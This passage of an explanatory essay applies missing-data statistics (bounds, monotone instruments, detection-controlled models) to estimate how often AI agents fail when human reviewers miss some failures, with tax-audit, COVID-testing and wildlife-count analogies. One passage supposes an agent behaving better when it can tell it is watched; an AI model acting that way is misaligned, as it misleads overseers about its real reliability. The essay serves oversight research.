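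Most of the margin at the upper end comes from the 20 records in unreviewed sessions, each of which may represent 50 failures. With a hundred times as much data, the margins would be a tenth as large, but the range of 0.25% to 2.66% would remain.

Floors estimated from a test also have sampling error, so the company should use a cautious value instead of the test's average. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but a cautious floor would be about 12%. When Chen and colleagues made this kind of correction for the toxicity data, the range widened from 49.7%–70.7% to 46.8%–74.4%.

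### Are such ranges too wide to be useful?

Statisticians raised this objection decades ago. In 1954, William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested that analysts of surveys with missing answers should allow for the worst case. They calculated the largest possible error of an estimate, which is related to the bounds here but also includes sampling error. According to Manski, Cochran later played down the suggestion because the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

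Manski replies that researchers who get a wide range should accept weaker conclusions than they would like. They can always narrow the range with stronger assumptions, but this makes the conclusion less credible, which he calls "the Law of Decreasing Credibility". He calls exact conclusions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude", and thinks researchers produce them partly because the public and other scientists reward definite answers. Weak assumptions can also be accepted by people who disagree about stronger ones. A manager who believes the company's failure rate is 0.5% and an auditor who believes it is 1% could both accept the range of 0.25% to 2.66%, provided they accept the floors.

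This is a good argument against false precision, but whether a wide range is useful depends on the decision. If the company would withdraw its agents at a failure rate above 5%, even the interval that includes sampling error, 0.22% to 3.08%, is enough to justify keeping them. If it would withdraw them above 1%, that interval doesn't settle the decision. A range of 0.25% to 90.08% would be too wide to settle it at almost any threshold.

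The ranges are least useful for judging trends. If every count in the company's log halved next month, the range would be about 0.13% to 1.33%. This overlaps with the current range, so the true failure rate could have risen. To say more, the company would have to assume something about how its catch rates change from month to month, or about how review effort relates to risk.

It could also collect a different kind of data. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, studied customer ratings, which many customers never leave. They had language models read every customer's service transcripts and assess how satisfied the customer was. In tests that combined real transcripts with partly simulated data, these assessments narrowed the range for the average rating by about 89%.

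The assessments may be inaccurate, but among equally satisfied customers they must not depend on whether the customer left a rating. A company could similarly have a model grade the transcript of every agent session, and use the carefully reviewed sessions to learn how the grades relate to real failures. This would require the careful review to be accurate, and the model to be as good at spotting failures in the other sessions as in the carefully reviewed ones. If careful review goes mostly to short, simple sessions, the model may well miss more of the failures in the long ones, and the narrower range could then exclude the true failure rate.

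## Can the variation in effort itself reveal what was missed?

The bounds so far treat the invented company's three groups of sessions separately. Because nothing in the calculation links the groups, the assumed floors are consistent with failures in 1.6% of carefully reviewed sessions and 0.3% of lightly reviewed ones, or in 0.8% of carefully reviewed sessions and 3% of lightly reviewed ones. But a company usually knows something about why some sessions get careful review and others get none, and that knowledge can narrow the range.

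### If effort is unrelated to failure

If the company randomly chooses how closely to review each session, the three groups contain failures at the same rate, apart from chance differences, so θ is one number instead of three. The recorded rates still differ, but only because the catch rates differ between groups.

Careful reviewers recorded failures in 0.8% of their sessions, so θ is at least 0.8% in that group and therefore in the others. The month had at least 800 failures, and the company recorded 250 of them. It can conclude, without assuming anything about how good its reviewers are, that it missed at least 550, more than two-thirds of the total.

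The upper bound is still 100%. If every session had failed and the catch rates had been 0.8%, 0.3% and 0.05%, the log would look the same. Comparing levels of effort reveals failures that light review misses and careful review catches, but not those that every level misses.

The comparison also identifies relative catch rates. Since r(e) = θ × s(e) and θ is the same in every group, it cancels when we divide one recorded rate by another:

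s(light) / s(careful) = r(light) / r(careful) = 0.3% / 0.8% = 37.5%.

Light reviewers catch 37.5% as many failures as careful ones would (about 29% to 49%, allowing for sampling error), and unreviewed sessions yield 6.25% as many. The company therefore needs to measure the catch rate at only one level of review. If a test showed that careful reviewers catch 80% of failures, the other two rates would be 30% and 5%, and θ would be 1%, as in the first of the two accounts of the log given earlier. The other account, in which every failure had a 50% chance of being logged, requires the three groups to fail at different rates, which the lottery rules out.

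Adding the floors on the catch rate gives three ranges for the same number:

| Oversight effort | Lower bound on θ | Floor on the catch rate | Upper bound on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 0.8% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Light review | 0.3% | 10% | 3% |
| No review | 0.05% | 2% | 2.5% |

The true failure rate has to be in all three ranges, so it is between 0.8% and 1.6%, or about 0.65% to 1.9% with sampling error. With the lottery, the upper bound depends only on the floor for careful review, as long as that floor is above 32%, whereas without the lottery it depended mainly on the floors for poorly watched sessions. If the floor for careful review were 8%, the upper bound from careful review would be 10%, so the overall upper bound would be the 2.5% from unreviewed sessions.

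The company can calculate θ exactly only if it knows that one level of effort catches every failure. If careful review caught every failure, θ would be 0.8%, but the results of *Looks Fine to Me* make that hard to believe.

The ranges might also fail to overlap. If the company assumed that light reviewers catch at least half of all failures, θ could be at most 0.6% in the sessions they reviewed, which conflicts with the 0.8% found by careful review. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap, so either the assumed minimum catch rate is wrong, some recorded failures are false alarms, or the two groups of sessions have different failure rates. Chen and colleagues likewise treat an empty range as evidence against the assumed error limits. Overlapping ranges are much weaker evidence for the assumptions, because many false assumptions would also produce them.

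### If effort follows risk

Few companies assign review at random, but many could say whether riskier work, meaning work more likely to contain a failure, tends to get more review or less.

If riskier work gets more review, carefully reviewed sessions have the highest failure rate and unreviewed ones the lowest. At most 1.6% of carefully reviewed sessions contain a failure, so the same limit applies to every other group and to the overall rate. The lower bound remains 0.25%, because finding failures in 0.8% of the riskiest sessions doesn't show that safer sessions fail as often.

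This upper bound doesn't require a floor for light review or for unreviewed sessions, so it no longer rises to 41.66% if the company drops the 2% floor.

If riskier work gets less review, the order is reversed. At least 0.8% of carefully reviewed sessions contain a failure, and the other groups fail at least as often, so the overall rate is at least 0.8%. Unreviewed sessions now have the highest failure rate, which is at most 2.5%, so the upper limit for lightly reviewed sessions falls from 3% to 2.5%. The limit for carefully reviewed sessions stays at 1.6%. At most 160 + 1,250 + 1,000 = 2,410 sessions contain a failure, or 2.41%. Without the floor for unreviewed sessions, this upper bound would return to 41.66%.

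| Assumption about effort | Range without floors | Range with floors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% to 100% | 0.25% to 2.66% |
| Unrelated to failure | 0.8% to 100% | 0.8% to 1.6% |
| Riskier work gets more | 0.25% to 100% | 0.25% to 1.6% |
| Riskier work gets less | 0.8% to 100% | 0.8% to 2.41% |

A company that is sure review effort either rises or falls consistently with risk, but doesn't know which, can only conclude that θ is between 0.25% and 2.41%, which is barely narrower than the range with no assumptions. The pattern may also be mixed. Suppose the company reviews alarming sessions carefully, skims routine ones, and doesn't review long, complicated ones because they are too hard to follow. If the routine sessions have the lowest failure rate, θ is between 0.35% and 1.96%.

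### Which direction fits AI agents?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy agents to match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. Software projects seem to do something similar, since they review agents' bug fixes more often than the agents' changes to tests.

In Anthropic's usage data, people were involved in a smaller share of actions on complex tasks than on simple ones, which suggests that harder work gets less oversight. But Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often as tasks became more complex, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. So a company might conclude that complex work gets less oversight if it measured effort by approvals, but more if it measured effort by interventions.

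Guidance about risk also mostly concerns how much harm a failure would do, not how likely the failure is. When Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million actions for risk, the lowest score meant that an action would do no harm if it went wrong. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 out of 10 and sending meeting reminders scored 1.7, but an agent may well be more reliable at looking up a record than at writing a reminder. A company that carefully reviews every command run on its production database may be reviewing some of its agent's simplest and most reliable work. The upper bound of 1.6% would then be unjustified, even though the company had followed the guidance.

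The assumption is more credible when applied within each type of task. Among database changes, for example, reviewers may well look hardest at those that seem most likely to go wrong. The company can calculate bounds for each type and average them, weighted by number of sessions.

### The general method

Economists would call effort in the lottery case an **instrumental variable**. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) defines this as an observed characteristic that divides people into groups with the same average outcome under a given treatment. Manski and Pepper note that researchers often dispute whether a particular characteristic qualifies. Their alternative, first circulated in 1998, is a **monotone instrumental variable**, which allows the group averages to differ as long as they never fall as the characteristic rises.

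Manski and Pepper originally applied their method to wages in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*. They assumed that, among people with the same amount of schooling, those with higher aptitude test scores would on average earn at least as much as those with lower scores. This assumption alone narrowed the bounds very little, but combined with other assumptions about schooling and wages it gave fairly tight ones. Similarly, knowing that riskier work gets more review does not narrow the company's bounds until the company adds a lower limit on the catch rate.

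The method has three steps:

1. Calculate bounds for each group separately, and put the groups in the assumed order, from lowest average to highest.
2. Raise each group's lower bound to the highest lower bound found in that group or any group before it. Reduce its upper bound to the lowest upper bound found in that group or any group after it.
3. Average the results, weighting each group by its size.

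Manski and Pepper show that no tighter bounds are possible without more information. They also show that the assumption changes nothing if the separate bounds already rise in the assumed order, but if the bounds fall, it tightens them as much as assuming that the averages are equal. The company's recorded rates rise with effort, so assuming that risk also rises with effort leaves the lower bound at 0.25%.

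### A precedent from infection testing

Health authorities faced a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. By April 6, 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, mostly people with symptoms or contact with an infected person. The tests also missed some infections. Manski and Molinari point out in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) that without any assumption about untested people, the possible values for the share infected would span more than 99 percentage points.

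They assumed instead that tested people were at least as likely to be infected as untested people, which is like assuming that riskier work gets more review. They considered this highly credible because the testing criteria selected people who were likely to be infected. They also assumed that positive results were correct and that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected.

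In Illinois, 19.5% of tests were positive. If at most 40% of the negative results were wrong, the infection rate among tested people was at most 19.5% + 40% × 80.5% = 51.7%. The rate among untested people was assumed to be no higher. The lower bound includes only infections among tested people, about 0.1% of the population.

In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2020) kept the assumption about who got tested but objected to the one about negative results. If up to 40% of people with negative results may be infected, the upper bound can't fall below 40%, even if every test is negative. He assumed instead that the tests catch between 70% and 95% of infections. The upper bound is then the share of positive tests divided by 0.7, just as the company divides its recorded rate under careful review by 0.5.

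| April 6, 2020 | Share tested | Positive tests | Infected, by Manski and Molinari's bounds | Infected, by Stoye's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% | 0.1% to 27.9% |
| New York | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% | 0.7% to 58.3% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% | 0.2% to 26.3% |

These ranges are wide but still informative. By that date, 12.5% of Italians with a confirmed infection had died, but Manski and Molinari showed that the death rate among all infected Italians was at most 8.6%. Stoye's tighter bounds conflicted with speculation that the disease was no deadlier than flu. By April 24, his minimum death rate for infected Italians was 0.26%, compared with 0.10% under the earlier assumptions.

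Stoye also shows how much a stronger assumption about selection would lower the upper bound. If infected people's odds of being tested were at least twice those of uninfected people, Italy's upper bound on April 6 would fall from 26.3% to 15.3%. By the same formula, if the odds of careful review are at least twice as high for sessions that contain a failure as for other sessions, the company's upper bound falls from 1.6% to about 0.9%. To defend this assumption, the company would need evidence about how well its staff can tell in advance which sessions will fail.

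Manski and Molinari narrowed their bounds a little further by using the date as a monotone instrumental variable. The share of people who have ever had an infection can't fall over time, so a later upper bound also applies to earlier dates. The failure rate of agents can rise or fall with every update, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to it.

### Comparing reviewers

People differ in how carefully they review, so a company may have useful variation in effort even if it asks everyone to be equally careful. If it assigns each session to whichever reviewer is free next, the reviewers should receive similar mixtures of work, at least within the same shift. Differences between their records then mostly reflect the reviewers, not the agents.

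These differences have two sources. **Skill** is how well a reviewer can distinguish failures from harmless work. The **threshold** is how suspicious a session has to look before the reviewer flags it. A reviewer who lowers the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms, while one who becomes more skilled can catch more without extra false alarms.

Suppose two of the invented company's careful reviewers each get 5,000 randomly chosen sessions, with 50 failures in each batch, so that the true rate is 1%:

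| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged | 50 | 85 |
| Real failures among them | 45 | 35 |
| False alarms | 5 | 50 |
| Failures missed | 5 | 15 |

Reviewer B flags far more sessions than Reviewer A but misses three times as many failures. An analyst who assumed that the two differ only in effort would conclude from B's flags that the failure rate is at least 1.7%, which is above the true rate. If the company rechecks the flagged sessions and drops the false alarms, the recorded rates are 0.9% for A and 0.7% for B, so the lower bound is 0.9%. Pooling the two reviewers' records would weaken the bound to 0.8%.

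Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found a pattern like this among radiologists. They studied chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, where chance largely determined which radiologist read each X-ray. If a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within days, that suggested the radiologist had missed it.

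Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They would have missed fewer if radiologists had differed only in their thresholds. In Chan, Gentzkow and Yu's model, skill accounts for roughly two-fifths of the variation in diagnosis rates. The model also suggests that the pattern arises because radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm, so those who are less sure of their judgement diagnose more often to be safe.

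Their method depends on some missed cases coming to light later, which happens less reliably with an agent's failures. Someone will probably notice a deleted file eventually, but a subtle error in a calculation may never be found. And if the company knows only how many sessions each reviewer flagged, it can't separate reviewers' skill from their threshold for flagging.

Manski and Pepper warn that bounds of this kind tend to be too narrow in finite samples, because the highest of several estimates is often too high by chance. Suppose 20 equally good reviewers split the 10,000 carefully reviewed sessions evenly. Each would record four failures on average, but the highest count would typically be about eight. That reviewer's records would give a lower bound of 1.6%, twice the 0.8% that the pooled records support. Even the gap between 45 and 35 in the table could easily be chance. The company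 should therefore compare reviewers only when each has many records, or correct for this bias, for example with the method Manski and Pepper describe.

### When effort and failure affect each other

Even when a lottery sets the review effort, the groups can have different failure rates if review affects what agents do or if failures affect how hard people look.

Reviewers may start with a quick skim and switch to careful review when they notice something wrong. If the log shows only the final level of effort, a session can count as carefully reviewed because it contained a failure. Suppose 50 of the company's 80 records under careful review came from sessions that the lottery had assigned to light review. Grouped by assignment, careful review has 30 records in 9,950 sessions (0.30%), and light review has 200 in 50,050 (0.40%). The lower bound is then 0.40%, and the earlier 0.8% resulted from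 grouping sessions by final effort. The company can avoid this error by logging the level of effort it assigned before anyone opened the session.

The range that assumes riskier work gets more review still holds despite this problem. Its lower bound counts only recorded failures. Its upper bound of 1.6% holds if the 50% floor does, because switching to careful review after seeing a failure does put riskier sessions under careful review.

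After finding a failure, reviewers may also check the next sessions more carefully, as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* possibly did. If the failure was an isolated accident, the extra effort is unrelated to the risk of those sessions, and the company can compare them with sessions from weeks when reviewers found no failure. But if the failure came from a faulty update that is still in use, the sessions that reviewers check more carefully are also riskier.

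Long quiet periods have the opposite effect. Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of AI systems weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, so a review logged as "careful" may catch less in December than in June. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements once agents have proved reliable. That is sensible only if the company measures reliability well, rather than relying on the number of recorded failures.

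Suppose the invented company relaxes review every time recorded failures fall by at least a tenth. After one good month, it moves 5,000 sessions from careful to light review. As calculated earlier, this alone reduces recorded failures from 250 to 225, a fall of 10%, so the company moves the other 5,000. Recorded failures then fall another 11%, to 200, and under its rule the company would relax review again, although the agents have not changed. The company could prevent this by judging the agents by the recorded rate at a fixed level of effort, since the rates under careful and light review would stay at 0.8% and 0.3%. But this would not detect reviewers gradually becoming less attentive.

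Reviewers can also prevent failures by steering the agent before it goes wrong. This changes the failure rate as defined here, while blocking a bad command doesn't, because an attempt already counts as a failure. In Anthropic's sample of turns in which Claude Code stopped by itself, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% and clarifying a vague request in 13%. A user who answers carefully may prevent a failure that an inattentive user would have allowed.

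Under Manski and Pepper's distinction, "effort doesn't affect failure" can mean either that groups with different levels of effort have the same failure rate, or that a given session would have gone the same way whatever the effort. A lottery makes the groups alike at the start, but if attentive users then prevent failures, closely watched sessions will end up with a lower failure rate. So the company can't use the range of 0.8% to 1.6%.

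The company can still use the range for the case where riskier work gets less review, because in both cases closely watched sessions fail least and unwatched ones most. The overall failure rate is then between 0.8% and 2.41%. The rate in unwatched sessions, which indicates how often the agents would fail without reviewers, is between 0.8% and 2.5%. If the company also sends risky work to careful reviewers, the riskier work raises the failure rate in those sessions while the reviewers' steering lowers it. Unless the company knows which effect is larger, it must return to the wider range of 0.25% to 2.66%.

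Inspection can change behaviour just by being visible. Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber (2026), in *Visible or Covert?*, studied 178,686 records of ticket inspections by uniformed and plain-clothes inspectors on PostAuto, Switzerland's largest regional bus operator. After adjusting for characteristics of the bus lines and earlier inspections, they estimated that wearing uniforms led inspectors to catch 0.156 fewer fare evaders an hour, or about 26% of the average.

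Wallimann and colleagues suggest that this may be deterrence, with passengers buying a ticket when they see a uniform. But evaders might also get off the bus or wait for the next one. They cite research from Lyon which found that visible inspections may underestimate evasion because people avoid them. Either response could produce the same number of caught evaders, the first by lowering the true evasion rate and the second by lowering the catch rate, so the inspection records alone can't distinguish them. PostAuto also didn't assign the type of inspection at random, so some of the 26% may reflect differences between bus lines that the adjustment missed.

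An agent that can tell when a person is watching might similarly behave better in closely watched sessions, and so might the employee giving it instructions. Failure rates from those sessions would then underestimate the rate in the rest. The company can avoid both this problem and the effects of steering by randomly choosing sessions for careful review after they have finished. The review then can't change what happened, and no one can know in advance which sessions will be chosen.

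## Can a statistical model of detection supply a single number?

If the invented company assigns review effort by lottery and accepts the floors on the catch rate, its true failure rate is between 0.8% and 1.6%. A manager budgeting for failures or choosing between two agents may want a single figure. An analyst can produce one by assuming a mathematical form for how the catch rate rises with effort. Economists have long used a similar approach to estimate violations that inspectors often miss, especially tax evasion.

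### One equation for the failure, another for its detection

These methods grew out of work on a different kind of missing data. Economists studying women's wages see wages only for women who have jobs, who may differ from other women in ways that also affect pay. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the resulting bias as if the analyst had left a variable out of the wage equation. To correct it, the analyst first estimates each woman's probability of having a job, then uses that probability to calculate the missing variable and adds the variable to the equation. Heckman's specific results assume that the unexplained influences follow a normal distribution.

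An analyst studying wages knows which ones are missing, but an analyst studying agent sessions can't tell from the log whether a session with no recorded failure went well or contains a failure that everybody missed. Jonathan Feinstein developed a family of models for this situation, named after his 1990 paper *Detection Controlled Estimation*, and applied them to tax returns and to safety violations at nuclear power plants.

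In the version for yes-or-no outcomes, the analyst writes one equation for the true failure rate and one for the catch rate:

θ(x) = F(β₀ + βx)

s(z) = G(γ₀ + γz)

Here x describes the work, including the task type and agent version, and z describes the review, including the reviewer and the level of effort. F and G are curves that turn any number into a probability. The analyst chooses the curves and estimates β₀, β, γ₀ and γ from the log.

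Without false alarms, a session produces a record with probability θ(x)s(z). The probability of no record has two parts:

1 − θ(x)s(z) = [1 − θ(x)] + θ(x)[1 − s(z)]

The first part is the probability that nothing went wrong, and the second is the probability of a missed failure. The **likelihood** is the probability of the whole log for given values of the unknowns. If sessions are independent, it is the product of θs for each session with a record and 1 − θs for each session without one. A computer then searches for the values that maximize the likelihood.

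The fitted model also gives the probability that a session with no recorded failure did fail, which is θ(1 − s)/(1 − θs). If 1% of sessions fail and the catch rates are 80%, 30% and 5%, this probability is 0.2% after careful review, 0.7% after light review and 0.95% after no review.

So far, the model assumes that the unexplained parts of the two equations are unrelated. That assumption fails if reviewers look harder when they notice warning signs that the log doesn't contain, such as an odd message from the agent. The analyst can allow for this by adding a correlation, ρ (rho), between the unexplained parts. If ρ is positive, sessions that are unexpectedly prone to failure also tend to get unexpectedly close scrutiny, so reviewers catch a larger share of actual failures than the second equation alone would imply. Adding ρ gives the analyst one more unknown to estimate from the same log.

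### The tax audits

The best-known application is Feinstein (1991), *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*. It used research audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) of 2,267 tax returns for 1982 and 3,050 for 1985. Examiners found understated income on about two-thirds of returns, weighted to represent all taxpayers. An examiner may find only part of what a taxpayer hid, so the paper's model has one equation for the amount of evasion and another for the fraction detected.

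Differences between examiners provided much of the information about detection. In each year, 43 examiners had audited at least 15 of the returns, and Feinstein estimated a separate detection rate for each. In the raw data, the share of returns on which an examiner found something ranged from 25% to over 90%. Large differences remained after he adjusted for the taxpayers' income, type of business and other characteristics. On average, examiners detected about 50% of the evasion.

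This gave multipliers of 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, so each dollar of detected evasion corresponded to almost two dollars of total evasion. The paper reports margins of 0.42 and 0.49, labeled as 90% intervals in the text but as standard errors in a table. If they are standard errors, the 90% interval for 1982 is much wider, from about 1.25 to 2.63.

The IRS already had its own estimates, based mainly on a 1976 study in which examiners with extra information about taxpayers' income re-examined some returns. For people who filed a return, the IRS put the lost tax at $46.2 billion in 1982, and Feinstein's method gave $47 billion. For 1987, the figures were $67 billion and about $66 billion. Feinstein thought this close agreement between very different methods substantially improved confidence in both.

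The agreement is real evidence, but it depends on which version of the model we use. Feinstein also tried a version that assumes examiners catch every overstated deduction, since deductions leave a paper trail, and estimates a multiplier only for hidden income. The overall multiplier was then 2.01 for 1982 but 2.77 for 1985. The second figure implies about 41% more evasion than the preferred estimate for that year.

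Some of the other results were odd. Feinstein's separate estimates for deductions and income suggested that examiners caught overstated deductions slightly less often than hidden income, a result he called "somewhat troubling". The model also implied that senior examiners detected less than junior examiners in 1982 (37% against 50%) but more in 1985 (52% against 34%). The senior examiners may have improved, as Feinstein suggests, but the estimates may also be unstable.

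When Feinstein allowed for correlated errors, the estimated correlation for 1982 was 0.8, which suggests that examiners looked harder at returns where they had reason to suspect evasion. The estimated detection rates then ranged only from 40% to 70%, so part of the apparent difference between examiners had come from the returns they handled.

### Why the level is harder to estimate than the differences

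Feinstein gives a simple example in which the method can't work. Suppose the probability of a violation is p₀ multiplied by a factor for the taxpayer's characteristics, and the probability of detecting it is q₀ multiplied by a factor for the examiner's. If both factors are exponential functions, the data determine only the product p₀q₀, because doubling p₀ and halving q₀ would leave the probability of every observation unchanged. The analyst could still learn that one examiner catches twice as much as another, or that farmers evade more than wage earners, but not how much evasion there is.

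According to Feinstein's analysis, this is the only form for which the level formally can't be identified. With other curves, the analyst can identify the level from the curve's shape. A catch rate can't exceed 100%, so it must eventually flatten out as effort or skill increases. If the analyst has assumed exactly how it flattens, they can infer from the data how far along the curve the reviewers are. Economists call this identification by functional form. *The bivariate probit model, maximum likelihood estimation, pseudo true parameters* (Li, Poskitt and Zhao, 2019) studies how it affects estimates from a related pair of equations.

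In effect, the tax study identifies a group of "best" examiners, gives them the highest detection rates, and rates everyone else by comparison. Different versions of the model estimated that these examiners detected from about 75% to over 90% of evasion, but nobody had measured their performance directly. If all comparisons between examiners were right, but the best examiners' true rate were 75% and the analyst put it at 90%, the estimate of total evasion would need to rise by a fifth.

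### Three curves through the same log

The invented company's log shows how much the choice of curve can matter. Suppose the company sets effort by lottery, so θ is the same at every level. Suppose also that its analyst scores effort e as 0 for no review, 1 for light and 2 for careful. The catch rate is then s(e) = G(a + be). The log has three recorded rates and there are three unknowns, a, b and θ, so the analyst can solve for all of them once they choose G.

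A common choice is the **logit** curve, in which each step of effort multiplies the odds of a catch by the same factor. If r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the recorded rates for none, light and careful review, the solution is

θ = [r₁²(r₀ + r₂) − 2r₀r₁r₂] / (r₁² − r₀r₂).

With detected failure rates of 0.05%, 0.3% and 0.8%, this gives an estimated true failure rate of 1.05%. The odds of catching a failure are then 0.05, 0.4 and 3.2, increasing eightfold at each step.

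The **probit** curve looks similar but follows the normal distribution. The **complementary log-log** curve rises slowly and then approaches 100% quickly. It would be a natural choice if every failure left many small clues, reviewers needed to notice only one, and each step of effort multiplied the average number they noticed.

| Curve | True failure rate | Catch rate, no review | Catch rate, light review | Catch rate, careful review |
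|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.83% | 6% | 36% | 96% |
| Logit | 1.05% | 5% | 29% | 76% |
| Probit | 1.29% | 4% | 23% | 62% |

All three curves reproduce the recorded rates exactly, so a test of fit cannot distinguish them. They imply about 830, 1,050 and 1,290 failures in the month. All three results fall within the 0.8% to 1.6% range given by the lottery and the floors, but reporting only one would hide the disagreement. If the curve can have any shape, every θ from 0.8% to 100% fits equally well, because the analyst can set each catch rate to r(e)/θ.

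Other reasonable-looking choices change the estimate further. The mirror image of the complementary log-log curve, which rises quickly and approaches 100% slowly, gives a true failure rate of 2.62%. Careful reviewers would then catch only 31% of failures, so the 50% floor rules this curve out. If the analyst scores careful review as 3 instead of 2, because it takes three times as long as light review, the logit estimate falls from 1.05% to 0.82%.

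Sampling error adds to the problem because the formula amplifies small differences. If 25 failures had come to light in unreviewed sessions instead of 20, which could easily happen by chance, the logit estimate would rise from 1.05% to 1.19%, adding about 140 estimated failures. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.25 percentage points.

With a hundred times as much data, the 95% interval for the logit estimate would shrink to about 1.00% to 1.10%. It would then exclude the estimates from the other two curves, although all three curves would still fit the data.

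The company could try to test the curves by adding a fourth level of effort halfway between light and careful review. The probit, logit and complementary log-log curves predict recorded rates of 0.54%, 0.56% and 0.58% there. Distinguishing the first two would take roughly half a million sessions at that level. The curves differ more at a level above careful review, where they predict 1.17%, 1.01% and 0.83%, but a company that can review that thoroughly has less need for a curve.

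### What the models do well

Models can use much more of the log than bounds can. Suppose the company sorts its sessions by 20 types of task, 5 versions of the agent and 3 levels of effort. The 300 combinations average fewer than one recorded failure each, so separate bounds would be nearly useless. A model in which the effects of task, version and effort combine without interacting needs only about 25 weights. It can estimate whether a new version fails more often than the old one, after adjusting for people's closer review of the new one.

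Comparing the failure rates of two versions of an agent depends much less on the detection curve than estimating either rate does. When failures are rare and the same mix of reviewers handles both versions, the catch rate largely cancels out of the ratio between their failure rates, but it doesn't cancel if one version's failures are harder to spot.

The analyst also has to decide which equation each variable belongs in. Long sessions may contain more failures, and those failures may be harder to find. If length doubles the failure rate and halves the catch rate, the recorded rate doesn't change, and an analyst who left length out of both equations would see no sign of a mistake. Feinstein found that examiners seemed to detect a larger share of evasion on tax returns with more forms. They may have tried harder on complicated returns, or those returns may have contained more evasion, and he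 couldn't test which explanation was right.

The model is easier to estimate when a variable affects only one of the two probabilities. If reviewers are assigned at random, for example, the reviewer's identity belongs only in the detection equation. In 1980, the econometrician Dale Poirier worked out the conditions under which the probit version with correlated errors is identified. *Bivariate probit with partial observability*, a documentation page for the statistics program Stata, warns that the model is particularly hard to estimate when both equations use the same variables, and that it may not be identified at all.

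### Thirty years of use

The IRS later used Feinstein's approach in its official estimates. To account for undetected evasion, the IRS adjusts what examiners found to match what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), from the office that audits US federal agencies for Congress, reports that this adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting in 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

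The adjustment differs between types of income. It raised the estimate for sole proprietors by over 135%, from $34 billion to $80 billion, compared with about 92% for individuals overall. If those differences are right, they show managers where better training for examiners would help most.

But IRS officials told GAO they don't know whether the method's total is too high or too low. The total is too low if every examiner misses some kinds of evasion, because even the best examiner then sets too low a standard. False alarms can make it too high, since an examiner who wrongly reports evasion looks like a good one. The officials said testing the method in the field is difficult because the IRS can't audit the same taxpayer twice.

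There is good evidence that examiners miss some kinds of evasion almost completely. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) studied random audits of returns for 2006–2013. Examiners found that taxpayers had left 4.0% of their income unreported, while the official figure, which includes the model's adjustment, was 11%. The paper also examined taxpayers who later disclosed hidden offshore accounts. Random audits conducted while this evasion was taking place had almost never detected it.

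Audits of individuals also usually did not examine the businesses they owned. A small programme of random audits of one type of private business found that these businesses failed to report about 20% of their net income.

When Guyton and colleagues added estimates for both kinds of evasion, the national total was only slightly higher than the IRS's standard figure, but the distribution changed much more. The richest 1% accounted for 11.4% of unreported income in the random audits, and the additions raised their share by 9 to 33 percentage points. A model may therefore give a reasonable total but little information about where the missed violations are.

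The invented company would have the same problem with an error that none of its reviewers can recognise, such as a subtle flaw in a statistical calculation, because the fitted curve covers only the failures that somebody can find.

The IRS has been looking for a replacement, and in July 2025 it told GAO that it was working with an outside group on a new method for estimating undetected evasion. It planned to use the method in a publication due in summer 2026. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, reports that the update due in autumn 2025 was still delayed after the head of the IRS told Congress in April 2026 about a review of the figures. Johnson, who started the agency's current research programme, wants better measures of what audits miss, but he also argues that the IRS should keep publishing the existing estimates on schedule. Without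 timely updates, he says, policymakers will have less evidence of how changes in law and staffing affect compliance.

### The dispute over counting animals

Ecologists argue about a similar shortcut. Suppose a site has N birds, and an observer detects each one with probability p on each visit. The counts average Np, and their variance between visits is Np(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the average gives 1 − p, so steadier counts suggest that the observer sees a larger share of the birds. If the counts average 6 and have a variance of 3, p is 50% and there are 12 birds.

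In 2004, J. Andrew Royle proposed N-mixture models, which combine repeated counts from many sites. They became popular because observers don't have to mark or recognise individual animals. Richard Barker and colleagues objected in 2018 that you can't tell from counts alone whether the assumptions about detection are right, and that the estimated number of animals can depend heavily on those assumptions.

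In the single-site example, suppose the observer detects 36.5% of the birds on wet days and 63.5% on dry days. If wet and dry days are equally common, the average detection rate is still 50%, but the variance of the counts rises from 3 to about 5.4. The same formula now gives a detection rate of 10% and about 60 birds, although there are still 12.

Marc Kéry, also in 2018, tested the models on 137 sets of bird counts. He found almost no estimation problems when the model assumed that bird numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent random counts. With a more flexible distribution, a quarter of the sets had estimation problems, even though that version often scored better on standard criteria. These results give users of the simpler model some reassurance, though its stable estimates could still be wrong.

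The company would face the same difficulty if several reviewers checked one batch of sessions and reported only how many failures each found. A constant catch rate would be a poor assumption in that case, because Anthropic's testers were far less likely to catch a dangerous command late in a session.

### Stating the catch rate openly

An analyst who doesn't trust a curve to determine the catch rate can instead state a belief about the rate and calculate what that belief implies. In Bayesian statistics, this belief is called a **prior**, a probability distribution that the analyst chooses before seeing the data.

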